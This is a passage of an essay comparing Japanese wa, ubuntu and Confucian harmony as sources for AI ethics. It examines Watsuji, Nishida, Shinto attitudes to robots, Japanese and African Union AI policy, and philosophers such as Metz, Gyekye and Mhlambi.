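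Opinion of Watsuji has been divided ever since. Critics who thought his theory of the state dangerous dominated Japanese intellectual life until about 1975, and his admirers have become more vocal since the 1980s. The wider public viewed him more favorably from the beginning. Mishima (2016), in *Der Tennō-Diskurs bei Watsuji Tetsurō und Amano Teiyū*, reports that after the war he had a reputation as an "old liberal" untainted by the ideology of the *kokutai*.

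None of this refutes the idea that people exist between one another, which is a description that could be true under any government. The danger begins when somebody asks individuals to give something up for the sake of the whole. If a health ministry appeals to harmony when it wants everyone's medical records to train a national AI model, citizens need to know who decides what the whole requires and whether they can refuse. *Aidagara* provides no answer to either question. In the 1937 pamphlet, the emperor decides and individuals cannot refuse.

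The history also affects how far *wa* can represent Japan. In a review of *Mirror of Modernity* (1998), a collection of essays on Japan's invented traditions, Wright summarizes Itō Kimio's argument that governments engineered the modern idea of *wa* to win people's cooperation. The Meiji government (1868–1912) chose Prince Shōtoku as a symbol partly because of Article 1. He served as a moral example before the Second World War, a rallying point for the imperial cause during it, and a symbol of pacifism afterwards.

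Two other essays in the collection make related points about work and law. Andrew Gordon describes how prewar ideologues portrayed Japan as one big family and their successors portrayed it as a joint venture among equal partners. Frank Upham argues that the Japanese were historically quick to sue, and that the Meiji state spread the idea that lawsuits were foreign to them. Article 5 of the Seventeen-Article Constitution, which mentions a thousand complaints a day, gives Upham's argument some incidental support.

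A recent or self-serving origin does not make a value false. Gordon also notes that workers can appeal to *wa* against their employers, because a company that calls itself a family takes on a family's obligations. But anyone who proposes *wa* for global AI principles because Japanese people have always believed in it is relying on a story that Japanese governments had reasons to promote.

### Software that reads emotions

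Some ethicists of technology have used Japanese philosophy to criticize "emotional AI", software that infers what people feel from their faces, voices, gaze or gestures. Organizations want to use it in places such as shops, schools, workplaces, cars and care homes. These ethicists draw on Watsuji and on Nishida Kitarō (1870–1945), who founded the Kyoto School of philosophy and was deeply influenced by Buddhism. They think both philosophers' ideas can reveal harms that a focus on individual rights may miss.

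They take the importance of groups from Watsuji. European data-protection law mainly covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and its philosophical basis is each person's right to self-determination. Suppose a city installs cameras that estimate the mood of a crowd and store no names or faces. Perhaps no individual can complain that the city has used their data, yet the police might come to treat a whole neighborhood as hostile. If privacy belongs partly to the relationships between people, the residents can complain as a group even if none of them could individually.

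Nishida thought that understanding should begin with the whole and only then turn to the parts, and he observed that Japanese art treats the background as integral to a picture. Emotional AI does the opposite when it isolates a face from its surroundings and measures it. For example, an employer's software might mark down a woman for frowning through a meeting when her father had gone into hospital that morning. She could not complain that the software was inaccurate, since she did frown. She would need a right to have the employer consider the context, and the software ought to make clear how little of it the camera captured.

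These are good objections, but they are not unique to Japan. Critics of emotional AI elsewhere already complain that it ignores context, and human rights lawyers already recognize that groups can have rights. The same ethicists also quote a Chinese source, Confucius, whose advice not to presume intimacy with others fits the case of a shop display that offers sympathy to a stranger who looks sad. Watsuji and Nishida engaged constantly with European philosophy, and Watsuji developed his account of human beings in space partly as a criticism of Martin Heidegger's emphasis on time. Their ideas are Japanese because Japanese philosophers worked them out, though philosophers elsewhere could have done so too.

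Nishida's ethics is also hard to use as a basis for firm rules. He compared moral reality to a work of art that nobody ever finishes, and denied that good and evil are ultimate. Someone whom a camera has wrongly classed as dangerous may want more settled standards. The proposed solution is to let residents negotiate local agreements about new technology, but only within national and international law, so that betweenness can add to people's rights but not take them away.

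There is still a practical argument for justifying rules in local terms. Hiroshi Miyashita, an expert on data protection in Europe and Japan, thinks that "respect" resonates better in Japan than the European "dignity". If so, Japanese engineers might follow a privacy rule more willingly when their managers explain it in terms of respect. One could test this by trying both explanations.

### Does Shinto make the Japanese at ease with robots?

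A more popular claim about Japan, which has little to do with *wa*, is that Shinto leads Japanese people to welcome robots, while Westerners, who set human beings apart from everything else, fear them. Shinto recognizes *kami*, spirits that may belong to places, natural forces or things. The argument is that if a tree or a tool can have a spirit, so can a robot, and that there is no sharp line between the natural and the artificial.

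Some scholarship fits this picture. Naho Kitano treats animism as one of the foundations of Japanese robotics. Katsuno, who has studied robot builders, describes a widespread habit of attributing *kokoro*, or heart, to humanoid robots. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has written about Shinto-based rites for discarded robots such as Sony's robot dog AIBO.

A funeral for a robot dog shows that somebody was fond of the dog, but not that the owner would let a robot bathe her mother. Religious statistics are also weak evidence that people believe spirits animate objects. In a 2018 government survey, 69 per cent of the population practiced Shinto and 66.7 per cent Buddhism, so more than a third must have practiced both, and someone who takes part in a shrine festival need not hold that belief. This belief has also had Japanese opponents, including Fukuzawa Yukichi, a leading nineteenth-century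 modernizer.

The claim is also a comparison, so evidence about Japan alone cannot establish it. To test it, researchers would have to ask similar people in several countries the same questions, then check whether those with animist beliefs were the ones who felt at ease. Otherwise, a difference between Japan and Germany could be due to age, experience with robots or the films people grew up with.

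In explaining why the country needed a new AI law in 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office said that Japan was "lagging behind in AI development and use" and that many citizens were concerned about AI. This does not suggest that Japanese people are unusually at ease with AI, though the statement does not compare attitudes across countries, and someone could be nervous about AI but fond of robots. Still, if Shinto made people comfortable with machines that seem to think, public concern would be an unlikely part of the case for a law.

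Japanese industry and government have both had reasons to favor the view that links robots to the country's animist tradition. Japan's trade ministry was funding a humanoid robotics project by 1998, and governments have since looked to robots and AI to help an aging society. Sony, which sells the robot dog AIBO, promises to use AI in harmony with society and to give people *kando*, a sense of wonder or emotion. A company that sells robots designed to seem affectionate benefits if buyers associate them with an ancient faith. Critics of the animist argument object that it makes deception seem respectable, for instance when a robot simulates fondness for a man with dementia.

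The document that comes closest to welcoming machines into society is *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), a set of nine articles that the researchers' professional body approved. The first eight cover members' own conduct, including promises to protect human rights, respect cultural diversity and be fair. Under Article 7, people who report misuse of AI should suffer no loss, a protection that the carer with the motion sensors needed. Article 9 requires AI to follow the same policies as the researchers if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

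Matsuo (2017), who chaired the ethics committee, gave reasons other than Shinto for Article 9, though a reader looking for Shinto could easily find it there. Researchers in Japan, Matsuo explained, had grown up dreaming of the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon, so many people could imagine AI as a member of society. Matsuo also compared the article to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, mentioned the European debate about legal personhood for robots, and said the committee wanted to start a discussion about what membership would mean. This makes the article seem more like a prompt for discussion than a statement of belief. The membership is also one-sided, since the AI takes on duties and gets nothing in return.

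Legal personality came up again in 2021, when governments were negotiating UNESCO's Recommendation. There was strong agreement to keep a provision against giving it to AI systems. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records Japan's comment that it was important not to close the door on the subject, because there was no international consensus on such issues and they might become pertinent in the future. Any cautious government could have given the same reasons. Diplomats sometimes keep their deeper motives to themselves, but that possibility doesn't justify attributing Japan's position to *kami*, *kyōsei* or Article 9.

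### Is there any *wa* in Japan's AI policy?

The Japanese government's main statement of AI ethics is the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which a council of academics, company executives and other specialists drew up in 2019. Its basic values are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The first of its seven principles is that the use of AI must not infringe the fundamental rights that the constitution and international standards guarantee. The council describes AI as a tool and says people must decide for themselves how to use it. Matsuo was also a member of this council, but its principles do not mention AI becoming a member of society.

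The council never mentions *wa* or harmony. It comes nearest when it hopes for a society in which people with different values can pursue their own well-being while society creates something new by "flexibly embracing them". That sounds a little like harmony without sameness, but a liberal could equally have said it, and the council presents it as an ideal of the modern world. The council also makes one allowance for local custom, on privacy, where it says the balance between using and protecting personal data should reflect a society's "cultural background and common understanding". A Japanese regulator could use that to argue that some information is less private in Japan than in France, or that it is more private, since the council does not indicate which.

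The similarity between Japanese and Western AI principles does not show who influenced whom. Japan may have copied Western principles, but Japanese officials may also have helped to write the principles that critics now call Western. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that Japanese experts presented their principles to the OECD group that was drafting its own recommendation on AI, and gives this as the reason the two are consistent. The ministry was describing its own achievement, so it may have overstated Japan's influence.

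Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, did not reintroduce *wa*. The Cabinet Office's outline gives the Act's purpose as improving people's lives and developing the national economy, and its basic principles cover research capacity, competitiveness, transparency and international leadership. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, one of the principles is "alignment", but this means consistency with Japan's existing laws on science and digital policy.

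Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that the Act sets no penalties. If a business fails in its obligations, the government can offer guidance and advice, and may publish the company's name. Officially, the government wanted to promote innovation while reducing risks, and heavy penalties could discourage the companies it hoped would catch up. Someone could also see *wa* in the preference for persuasion, backed by the threat of embarrassment in front of peers. But *wa* adds nothing to the official explanation unless officials or companies behave in ways that explanation cannot account for.

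The government approved guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI on 19 December 2025, and a national AI Basic Plan four days later. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) highlights the plan's support for "physical AI" and AI in science, a stronger AI Safety Institute, regional revitalization and inclusive growth. Physical AI includes robots, so a Shinto welcome for machines should matter here if it matters anywhere. But the priorities the firm describes are industrial and technical, and a country without a Shinto tradition could have chosen them.

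A state-funded project in Japan's Moonshot program aims to develop "harmoniousness", which the Japan Science and Technology Agency describes as an ability to move back and forth between perspectives. The researchers connect it with Nishida's philosophy of place and hope to build technology that supports it between individuals and within groups. A Japanese idea is thus shaping what these engineers are trying to make, though it imposes no duty on anyone else.

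In September 2025 the Boston Global Forum's *From Harmony to Humanity* (2025) proposed a constitution of seventeen articles for the age of AI, modelled on Prince Shōtoku's Seventeen-Article Constitution. The forum names harmony, propriety, the public good and deliberation as the principles it wants to carry over, but leaves out obedience to the lord, the subject of the prince's entire third article.

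## What does ubuntu ask of AI?

"Ubuntu" comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa, and means roughly "humanness". People usually explain it with the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, a person is a person through other persons. The saying is hard to deny as a description, since nobody learns to talk without someone to talk to, but people also use it to set a standard. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary*, an account of a paper on ubuntu and AI, that someone who harms the community may be *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person". The offender is still biologically human but has lost a standing that better conduct can restore.

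The word ubuntu was in use long before it became famous, and Yilma (2025) reports in *Ethics of AI in Africa* that the saying became its popular explanation only in the early 1990s. Writers on AI often add "I am because we are", a line the Kenyan theologian John Mbiti meant as a summary of African thinking in general.

Neither sentence is a practical guide for programmers or anyone else. People have to turn to philosophers for that, and philosophers disagree about how much of what a person is comes from the community.

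### From a saying to a moral principle

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that, in traditional African thought, people earn personhood over a lifetime by taking on duties to others. They can have more or less of it, and they can fail to attain it. Menkiti pointed to funerals, which in many communities are brief for a small child and elaborate for an elder, as a sign that the elder had become more of a person.

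This makes sense as an account of moral growth but would be alarming as a rule for deciding how to treat people. Suppose a town used AI to score residents on how much they helped their neighbors, and gave housing first to those with high scores. A recluse, or a woman who had quarreled with her husband's family, would do badly. Menkiti did not propose this. Still, if people have standing only as members in good repute, someone has to judge their repute, and people like the recluse will rarely have that role.

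Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher who studied the thought of the Akan people, believed Menkiti had gone too far. He quoted an Akan proverb that compares a clan to a group of trees, which seem huddled together from far away but stand separately up close. Gyekye argued that people are born into a community that shapes them, but are also born able to reason and choose, so they can criticize its values and sometimes reject them. He called this view moderate communitarianism. It recognizes individual rights, though Gyekye expected people to think about their duties first and allowed the common good to limit rights. The philosopher Bernard Matolino has objected that if duties usually take priority over rights, the moderate view is not so different from Menkiti's.

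Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, looked for a single principle that would explain many of the moral judgments common in sub-Saharan Africa. Under an early version, people should produce harmony and reduce discord, which could allow sacrificing one person to create more harmony among everyone else. Under the later version, an act is right if it respects people as beings capable of communal relationship, and wrong if it does not.

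Metz divides communal relationship, which is what harmony means here, into two parts. The first is identifying with others. People who do this think of themselves as "we" and willingly take part in joint projects, which rules out tricking or forcing each other. The second is solidarity, which means helping others out of sympathy and for their sake. Each part can exist without the other. The staff of a factory may feel like a team while the owner cares nothing for their health, and an anonymous donor may help people who will never think of her as one of them. Metz's ideal combines the two, as friends and close families do at their best.

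On Metz's view, people deserve respect because they are capable of such relationships, so the recluse deserves it too. A newborn cannot yet help anybody, but she can be loved and cared for, and that gives her a moral standing she would have to wait for on Menkiti's view. Metz's version is therefore the safest of the three for people whose community dislikes them. It is also the easiest to apply to a machine's decision.

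### A loan and a welfare claim

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a paper about algorithmic bias rather than ubuntu, describes a bank whose algorithm is less likely to approve loans for members of an ethnic minority. The difference in approval rates disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination in schools, housing and work has left the minority poorer on average, and so less likely to repay. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because its predictions are accurate, while others would call it biased because it widens an unjust gap in wealth.

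Suppose a bank turns down a market trader who wants a loan to buy a refrigerator for her stall. Someone applying Metz's principle would first consider whether the bank has treated her as a partner in a shared undertaking. It has failed to do so if it hides the real reason for the refusal or gives her no way to correct a mistake in her records. Solidarity is a separate requirement. Under it, the bank doesn't have to lend to her, because a loan she cannot repay would hurt her, but it must make some effort on her behalf, such as offering a smaller first loan or accepting her record with a local savings group in place of the credit history she lacks.

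Much of this would also appeal to a consumer lawyer who had never heard of ubuntu. The difference shows when the bank has acted correctly in telling the trader the truth, hearing her appeal and refusing her again, but nobody there bothers to use a cheap way of helping her. A reviewer who checks whether the bank respected her rights could find nothing wrong. On Metz's principle, the bank has still treated her badly, because it was indifferent to her. Some readers will think this standard is too demanding for a bank, which also has depositors to protect. Metz gives extra weight to existing relationships, which favors the depositors and disadvantages people who have never had an account.

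A system can also rely heavily on people's relationships without respecting them. A lending app might read the trader's contact list, score her partly on who her friends are, and message her relatives when she misses a payment. The app treats her as closely connected to others, but it uses those connections to pressure her. In a savings group, by contrast, the members know one another and have agreed to answer for each other.

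The obvious worry about automating welfare is that claimants will never reach a human being. A commentary on ITWeb, a South African technology news site, observes that people with more resources can often get around a badly designed automated service and speak to somebody, while everyone else is left with it. The writer calls this "inequality of presence" and proposes using ubuntu to diagnose it.

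However, Metz's principle doesn't favor human contact in every case. A machine that approves a disabled man's claim in a day does more for him than a friendly official who takes three months. An agency could let software approve clear claims and have its staff handle those the software would refuse, and telephone people before their payments stop. Whether the software can feel sympathy matters less here than whether the agency set it up to help claimants or only to save money.

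### Relationality, justice and inclusion

Metz has applied this approach to AI, mainly to argue against building machines that maximize utility. Others have used ubuntu to criticize the AI industry as a whole. In the much-cited 2020 paper *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi argues that AI has depended on a traditional Western view of personhood as rationality. On this view, a machine that reasons well looks like a candidate for personhood, and people judged to be less rational look like lesser persons. Mhlambi holds that this reasoning helped to justify colonial rule, and proposes making relationality the mark of a person instead.

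EngageMedia's *Alternative ethical frameworks for AI* lists five ways in which, according to Mhlambi, automated decision systems can violate ubuntu. Their designers can leave out marginalized communities. The systems can worsen existing social and racial biases, fail to account for how society is interconnected, turn people's digital selves into commodities, and concentrate data and resources in the hands of a few who can then harm everyone else.

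The point about interconnection is more distinctive than the objection to racial bias, which doesn't depend on ubuntu. Predictive policing, for instance, treats a young man as a set of data points. Wright explains that, in Mhlambi's view, this separates him from his community and weakens both, so the damage would extend beyond the people the software got wrong.

The attack on rationality is less convincing. Colonial governments did deny people rights on the ground that they were not rational enough, but this was false, and someone who thinks reason is what matters can say so. Replacing the test does not remove the danger either. If people can lose their personhood by failing their community, those with power can declare that they have failed, just as colonial governments declared people irrational. Wright even reads Mhlambi's account as allowing a machine to gain or lose personhood by how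 it serves a community. Metz avoids the problem by requiring only a capacity, but a defender of reason could also require only a capacity.

Mhlambi's later work is more conciliatory. *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), which Mhlambi wrote with Tiribelli, calls for making the principle of autonomy relational rather than discarding it. It argues that the usual version misses many ways in which AI can violate people's autonomy, especially harms tied to the legacy of colonization. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi also accepts that building AI with a commitment to fairness and consensus will be slow, "but that's fine". The delay may be a problem for a clinic that could use a diagnostic tool now, though clinics have also had reason to regret tools introduced too quickly.

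In *Algorithmic injustice*, the cognitive scientist Birhane (2021) draws a similar contrast between rationality and relationality but relies much less on ubuntu. Her approach also builds on Black feminist thought, the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's work on dialogue, complexity science and a school of cognitive science that studies minds as active and embodied. She mainly criticizes the habit of treating injustice as a technical fault. Engineers find that a model is biased, adjust the data and consider the problem solved, but the adjustment doesn't address the history of unequal treatment that caused the bias. She argues that they should begin with the people the system harms most, because people who have lived with an injustice know things about it that a dataset can't show.

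Birhane's approach would require the bank to consult the traders it had refused before deciding what a fair model would look like, and to accept that it might have to change its business or not automate lending at all. She says she is offering criticism, not solutions. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but a loan officer who has to decide on applications will need more. Her paper is also better evidence for relational ethics in general than for ubuntu, since she could drop ubuntu from her list of intellectual roots and reach the same conclusions.

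Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, focus more on who takes part. They argue that Congolese cobalt and African data help power AI, but Africans have little say in how it develops and may get little of the wealth, as happened in earlier industrial revolutions. They describe three groups who are badly served by the data. The "uncounted" are in no database, the "unaccounted" are only partly represented, and the "discounted" are on record but have too little money to interest the companies or governments that could serve them. Our market trader probably belongs to the third group. Better data would not help her much, because the bank already has data on her.

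Gwagwa and colleagues want ubuntu to guide how people put principles such as justice and solidarity into practice, not to replace those principles. They want it to encourage generosity and consensus and to ensure that Africans are asked on what terms they want to be included. They concede that relational ethics is not unique to Africa and say that ubuntu resonates with the golden rule of treating others as one would like to be treated.

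This concession weakens the case that ubuntu offers new moral content. If ubuntu amounts to the golden rule plus hospitality, most AI ethicists already accept it. But Gwagwa and colleagues also claim a "practical and symbolic benefit" from using an idea that comes from the region the industry has most neglected, and the idea needn't be new to have that benefit. The demand for inclusion doesn't depend on ubuntu either, because people whose minerals and data go into a technology have a claim to be consulted about it, whatever their philosophy.

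### What African governments have taken from it

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, adopted in July 2024, mentions ubuntu in its executive summary, in a list of what ethical principles for AI should respect. The strategy lists human rights and dignity first, then African culture and values. It gives a few examples of the latter in brackets, among them the inclusion of women and of vulnerable groups such as migrants, and ubuntu, which it describes as something that "respects collective community over individuality".

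Gyekye and Metz would both reject that definition because it sets the group above its members, which Metz calls holism. In the saying, a person depends on other persons, and no one ranks above anyone else. An official who took the phrase literally could use it to dismiss the trader's complaint for the good of the economy.

The bracketed phrase has little practical effect on the strategy, and none of the eight guiding principles mentions ubuntu. One principle commits African countries to the human rights in the Universal Declaration and in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty. The Charter probably adds more communal ethics than the phrase does, since it gives rights to peoples as well as individuals and lists duties that people owe to their families and society.

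Supporters of ubuntu would welcome some of the African Union's concrete proposals, though these don't depend on ubuntu. The Union wants public registers of the AI systems that governments use, with details of how to complain, and investment in language technology for African languages. It also promises ethics guidelines adapted to the African context. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, gives the implementation period as 2025 to 2030, so there is still time for those guidelines to cover ubuntu more fully.

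Yilma looked for African ethics in the national strategies of the five African countries that had published one in English: Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. None of the strategies names ubuntu. Mauritius used mainly rich countries' policies as its benchmark. Ghana planned to distribute the OECD and UNESCO guidelines, and Egypt, in its later charter for responsible AI, advertises that it was the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD's principles. South Africa led the development of an AI blueprint for the continent, with German funding, but the blueprint does not mention ubuntu either.

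Yilma concludes that national policies owe almost nothing to ubuntu, but makes a partial exception for Benin, which wants AI systems to take account of "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity, among other things. Yilma thinks these resemble the values of ubuntu. But people, planet, prosperity and peace are four of the five headings under which the United Nations presents its Sustainable Development Goals, and a government ministry is more likely to have taken them from there. If so, ubuntu has influenced national policies slightly less than Yilma concludes.

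The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the Charter, has shown more interest. In a 2021 resolution it called on governments to take African "values, norms and ethics" seriously in governing AI, and named ubuntu among them. In April 2025 it published a draft study of AI and human rights for comment. The draft describes ubuntu as an ethical framework that captures interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect. It recommends that African states and other stakeholders work out which values AI systems should embody. As Yilma complains, many people had hoped the commission would do this itself.

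### Is it too vague to guide anyone?

Yilma attributes this neglect to ubuntu being too unclear to use. Different writers call it a worldview, an ethic, an ideology or a philosophy, and the values they draw from it, such as solidarity and consensus, are broad and not distinctively African. A developer cannot work out what to build from the idea that a person is a person through others.

Writers who draw on ubuntu also disagree about privacy. Mhlambi condemns digital surveillance because it destroys privacy and with it human dignity, while others take ubuntu to favor openness among the members of a group over individual privacy. If a company asked both sides whether a family should be able to read a grandmother's messages to her chatbot, it might get opposite answers.

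A reasonable reply is that "fairness" also means different things in different guidelines, and nobody has concluded that AI ethics should give up on the word. People make such words usable by interpreting them, and Metz's principle interprets ubuntu precisely enough to apply to the market trader's loan. South African judges have interpreted ubuntu too. In 2004 the Constitutional Court refused to let the municipality of Port Elizabeth evict families from shacks on private land. Justice Albie Sachs appealed to ubuntu in the judgment and stressed that the parties should try mediation before asking a court for an eviction. A regulator could similarly ask a welfare agency to try mediation before cutting off somebody's benefits.

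But the more precisely someone defines ubuntu, the less they can claim to speak for everyone who uses the word. Millions of people know the saying, whereas Metz's principle is the work of one philosopher, and many people who value ubuntu have never heard of it and might not agree with it.

Many who write about AI have not tried to make ubuntu precise. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a sympathetic blog post, describes writers who list the familiar harms of AI and introduce ubuntu as the alternative without developing the idea further. The post also describes exceptions. Some writers have used ubuntu to rethink consent to data collection, since one person's data often reveal something about others who never agreed. They propose that communities govern data together as a shared resource. Mensah and van Wynsberghe, in work the post discusses, criticize patriarchal readings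 of ubuntu and draw attention to women farmers and caregivers who lose out to the mines and electronic waste sites that AI relies on. Anyone who appealed to communal harmony but left out these women would be expecting them to do all the adjusting.

### Does it belong to the past, or to one region?

In "The end of ubuntu" (2013), Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued that ubuntu suited small, close-knit communities that "industrialisation and modernity" have since displaced, and that political elites now promote it for their own purposes. Some evidence from South Africa supports their argument. The interim constitution of 1993 mentioned ubuntu, but the final one does not. Yilma cites research that found the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, often presented as an example of ubuntu, made no conscious attempt to use it, and also points to repeated attacks on African migrants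 there.

Metz replied the following year in "Just the beginning for ubuntu", arguing that Matolino and Kwindingwi had confused a way of life with a moral theory. People in Johannesburg may no longer live as villagers once did, but they can still have reason to treat each other as ubuntu recommends. The attacks on migrants violate the ethic but don't refute it, just as theft doesn't refute the rule against stealing. Politicians' abuse of the idea doesn't count against it either. Scholars had only recently begun to develop ubuntu as a theory, so Metz thought it was too soon to abandon it.

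This reply seems right as a defense of the theory. It also answers the worry about scale, since a bank cannot be friends with a million customers but can respect their capacity for friendship, for instance by not deceiving them. But the reply gives up the claim that ubuntu is how Africans live and think, which advocates in AI ethics often use to argue that global principles should include ubuntu. If few Africans now live by it, that argument is weaker, however good the theory is. Surveys, rather than philosophical argument, could show how many people still hold these values.

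The word "ubuntu" comes from southern Africa, which makes it difficult to claim that it represents the whole continent. Metz uses "African" ethics to mean ideas common among the black peoples south of the Sahara, which leaves out North Africa. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, likewise limits the term to the collectivist outlook of many sub-Saharan peoples. Segun argues that the corporate drive to adopt AI threatens two values found in nearly all published versions of sub-Saharan ethics: communal relationships and a dignity that depends on moral personhood.

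Gwagwa and colleagues are impatient with talk of African diversity, which they see as part of an agenda to keep Africans from taking a common position. Such a position may well be useful in negotiations, but Africa is diverse, and a Moroccan or Ethiopian delegate could reasonably object to a text that presents ubuntu, a Zulu word, as the ethics of the continent.

It is hard to settle the matter by looking at a single people, as an account from Ghana shows. Ammah, Lütge and colleagues (2024), in *AI4people*, examined the ethics of the Ga, who live mainly around Accra. They compared the prayer Ga families say when they first bring a newborn out of the house with the five principles of AI4People, a European project: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. They found a high degree of overlap, except on autonomy. AI4People gives individuals the right to decide for themselves,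 while the Ga pray "May our circle be intact", which Ammah and colleagues take to support deciding jointly or with guidance from kinsmen.

The overlap is less impressive than it sounds because Ammah and colleagues started from the European list, which Lütge had helped write, and looked for lines that matched it. They find support for explicability, the demand that people be able to understand an AI system and hold someone responsible for it, in a request that the kinsmen be able to provide for the child. Read this loosely, almost any blessing for a baby would agree with almost any set of AI principles. The clash over autonomy is more believable because they were looking for agreement, though the prayer doesn't cover what should happen when a grown child disagrees with the kinsmen.

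The account gives mixed evidence of ubuntu's reach. Ammah and colleagues offer Ga ethics as a West African addition to ubuntu, which suggests that ubuntu alone was not enough. But they also call ubuntu "central to the Ga ethos", citing Mogobe Ramose, a South African philosopher. The Ga may already have had a similar ethic, or Ammah and colleagues may have read a southern African idea into a Ghanaian prayer.

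Menkiti was Nigerian and Gyekye Ghanaian, and neither built his theory on the word "ubuntu", so relational thinking is not confined to southern Africa. African drafters therefore have good reason to name several traditions, as the African Union could still do in its promised guidelines. Ubuntu would then not have to represent all of Africa, just as Kant does not have to represent Europe when people read him for his arguments.

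## Do the three traditions mean the same thing by harmony?

Scholars have usually compared these traditions with Western ethics and seldom with one another. In August 2010 eight philosophers from four continents met in Grahamstown, South Africa, to discuss Confucianism and ubuntu side by side. Rhodes University's *Confucianism/Ubuntu Colloquium* (2010) describes the event as the first of its kind. It led to a joint paper by Thaddeus Metz and Daniel Bell, a political theorist who works on Confucianism.

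Bell and Metz (2011), in *Confucianism and Ubuntu*, identified three convictions that the two traditions share: a good life needs rich social ties, people owe more to those close to them, and moral wisdom tends to grow with age. They also found a disagreement between the traditions on each point. Metz (2017), in *Values in China as Compared to Africa*, extended the comparison to politics, business and everyday conversation. He thinks Chinese and African values are closer to each other than to typical Western ones, but that their ideas of harmony differ.

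Neither work covers Japan. The Japanese column below is based on the Seventeen-Article Constitution, Watsuji and research on nurses, so it is less certain than the other two.

| | Confucian *he* | Japanese *wa* | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does harmony need hierarchy? | Traditionally yes, but Li's definition does not require it | The Seventeen-Article Constitution assumes it; Watsuji's linked verse manages without it | No, though elders had more say |
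| Does difference have value? | Yes, harmony consists of it | Watsuji values it; Article 10 only tolerates it | Yes, as between friends, alongside a shared sense of "we" |
| Are duties stronger to those close to us? | Yes, above all to parents | Family roles matter, but officials must put the public first | Yes, but strangers deserve a generous welcome |
| What should a dissenter do? | Remonstrate with the superior, who should listen | Object calmly and politely, or keep quiet | Speak, and go on talking with the others |
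| Do nature and machines belong? | Nature often does; Zeng would add AI | Nature does; some researchers would add machines | Nature and ancestors often do; machines are in dispute |
| Is agreement the goal? | No | Often, at least outwardly | Yes, ideally unanimous agreement |

### Rank

Chinese and African ideas of harmony differ most over power. Many African societies had chiefs, but a chief would usually wait for the elders, or for all the adults concerned, to agree. Confucians have more often expected the best qualified people to decide for everyone's benefit. Metz thinks this helps explain why African philosophers tend to favor democracy by consensus, while many Confucian philosophers favor rule by the most able.

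It is less clear that Confucian harmony requires rank. Metz (2016), in *Confucian Harmony from an African Perspective*, points out that Chenyang Li's definition does not mention rank, and that friendship, one of the five basic relationships, is between equals. Li wants husbands and wives to be equals too, but appears to favor government by the best qualified. Metz argues that if the wiser person should rule, then the wiser spouse should run the household, and that if spouses should share power even when one is wiser, perhaps citizens should too. Metz suggests Li could reply that adults differ less in their fitness to run a home than in their fitness to run a country. But then the case for hierarchy would depend on facts about competence, and harmony itself would not require it.

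The African tradition was also less equal in practice than in theory, since the elders whose agreement counted were generally men. Metz relies mainly on African scholars for African values, but uses surveys and studies of behavior much more for China. The comparison is therefore partly between an African ideal and Chinese practice.

The Confucian and African traditions both accept age as a basis for rank. Bell and Metz quote an Igbo proverb that an old man sees sitting down what a young man cannot see standing up. They add that someone can grow old without becoming an elder if he never develops a good character. On their account of Confucianism, people keep improving morally in old age only if they want to and stay involved with others.

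### Difference and agreement

Confucians put the most emphasis on harmony needing difference, but they do not require warmth. On Metz's reading, two parties who dislike each other can still be in Confucian harmony if the tension between them produces something good for both. Ubuntu also requires people to think of themselves as "we" and take pride in one another's successes. Suppose two sisters can't stand each other, but their arguments produce an excellent schedule for looking after their mother. A Confucian could call that harmony, while Metz would say the sisters still lack a sense of "we".

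The Confucian and African traditions differ on the value of agreement. Confucius associated *tong*, which Bell and Metz translate as both "sameness" and "consensus", with petty people. Yet many African philosophers treat consensus as the ideal. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu proposed a parliament without parties that would adopt a policy only if every member agreed to it.

This resembles what Confucius looked down on, but Ju agreed with the duke before any discussion, whereas Wiredu's legislators would have to hear one another out first. Even then, the last holdout in a long meeting may agree just to end it. Bell and Metz speculate, plausibly, that consensus made sense in small, stable villages but looked hopeless to Confucius, who traveled among competing states.

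Japanese writers disagree about whether *wa* includes open dissent. Konishi, Yahiro and colleagues (2007), in *Harmony (Wa)*, distinguish it from *doh*, the Japanese reading of the character for *tong*. They explain *doh* as acting like everyone else to avoid causing trouble. Some of the nurses they studied had replaced *wa* with *doh*, and for them the slogan "workplace harmony" threatened their professional judgment. Others questioned a doctor's order that they thought would harm a patient, or talked with a mother who refused to tell her dying daughter the truth. They spoke calmly and modestly, the patient benefited, and everyone stayed on good terms.

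Konishi and colleagues call this *wa* "in its original Confucian meaning", which suggests that the silent nurses simply misunderstood it. But the text that made *wa* famous also advises people, in Article 10, to follow the multitude. How people understand *wa* therefore depends a lot on which articles they read. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *The Constitution of Prince Shotoku*, a classroom version, prints seven of the seventeen articles. It includes harmony and obedience to the ruler, but omits Article 10 and Article 17, which is about consulting others.

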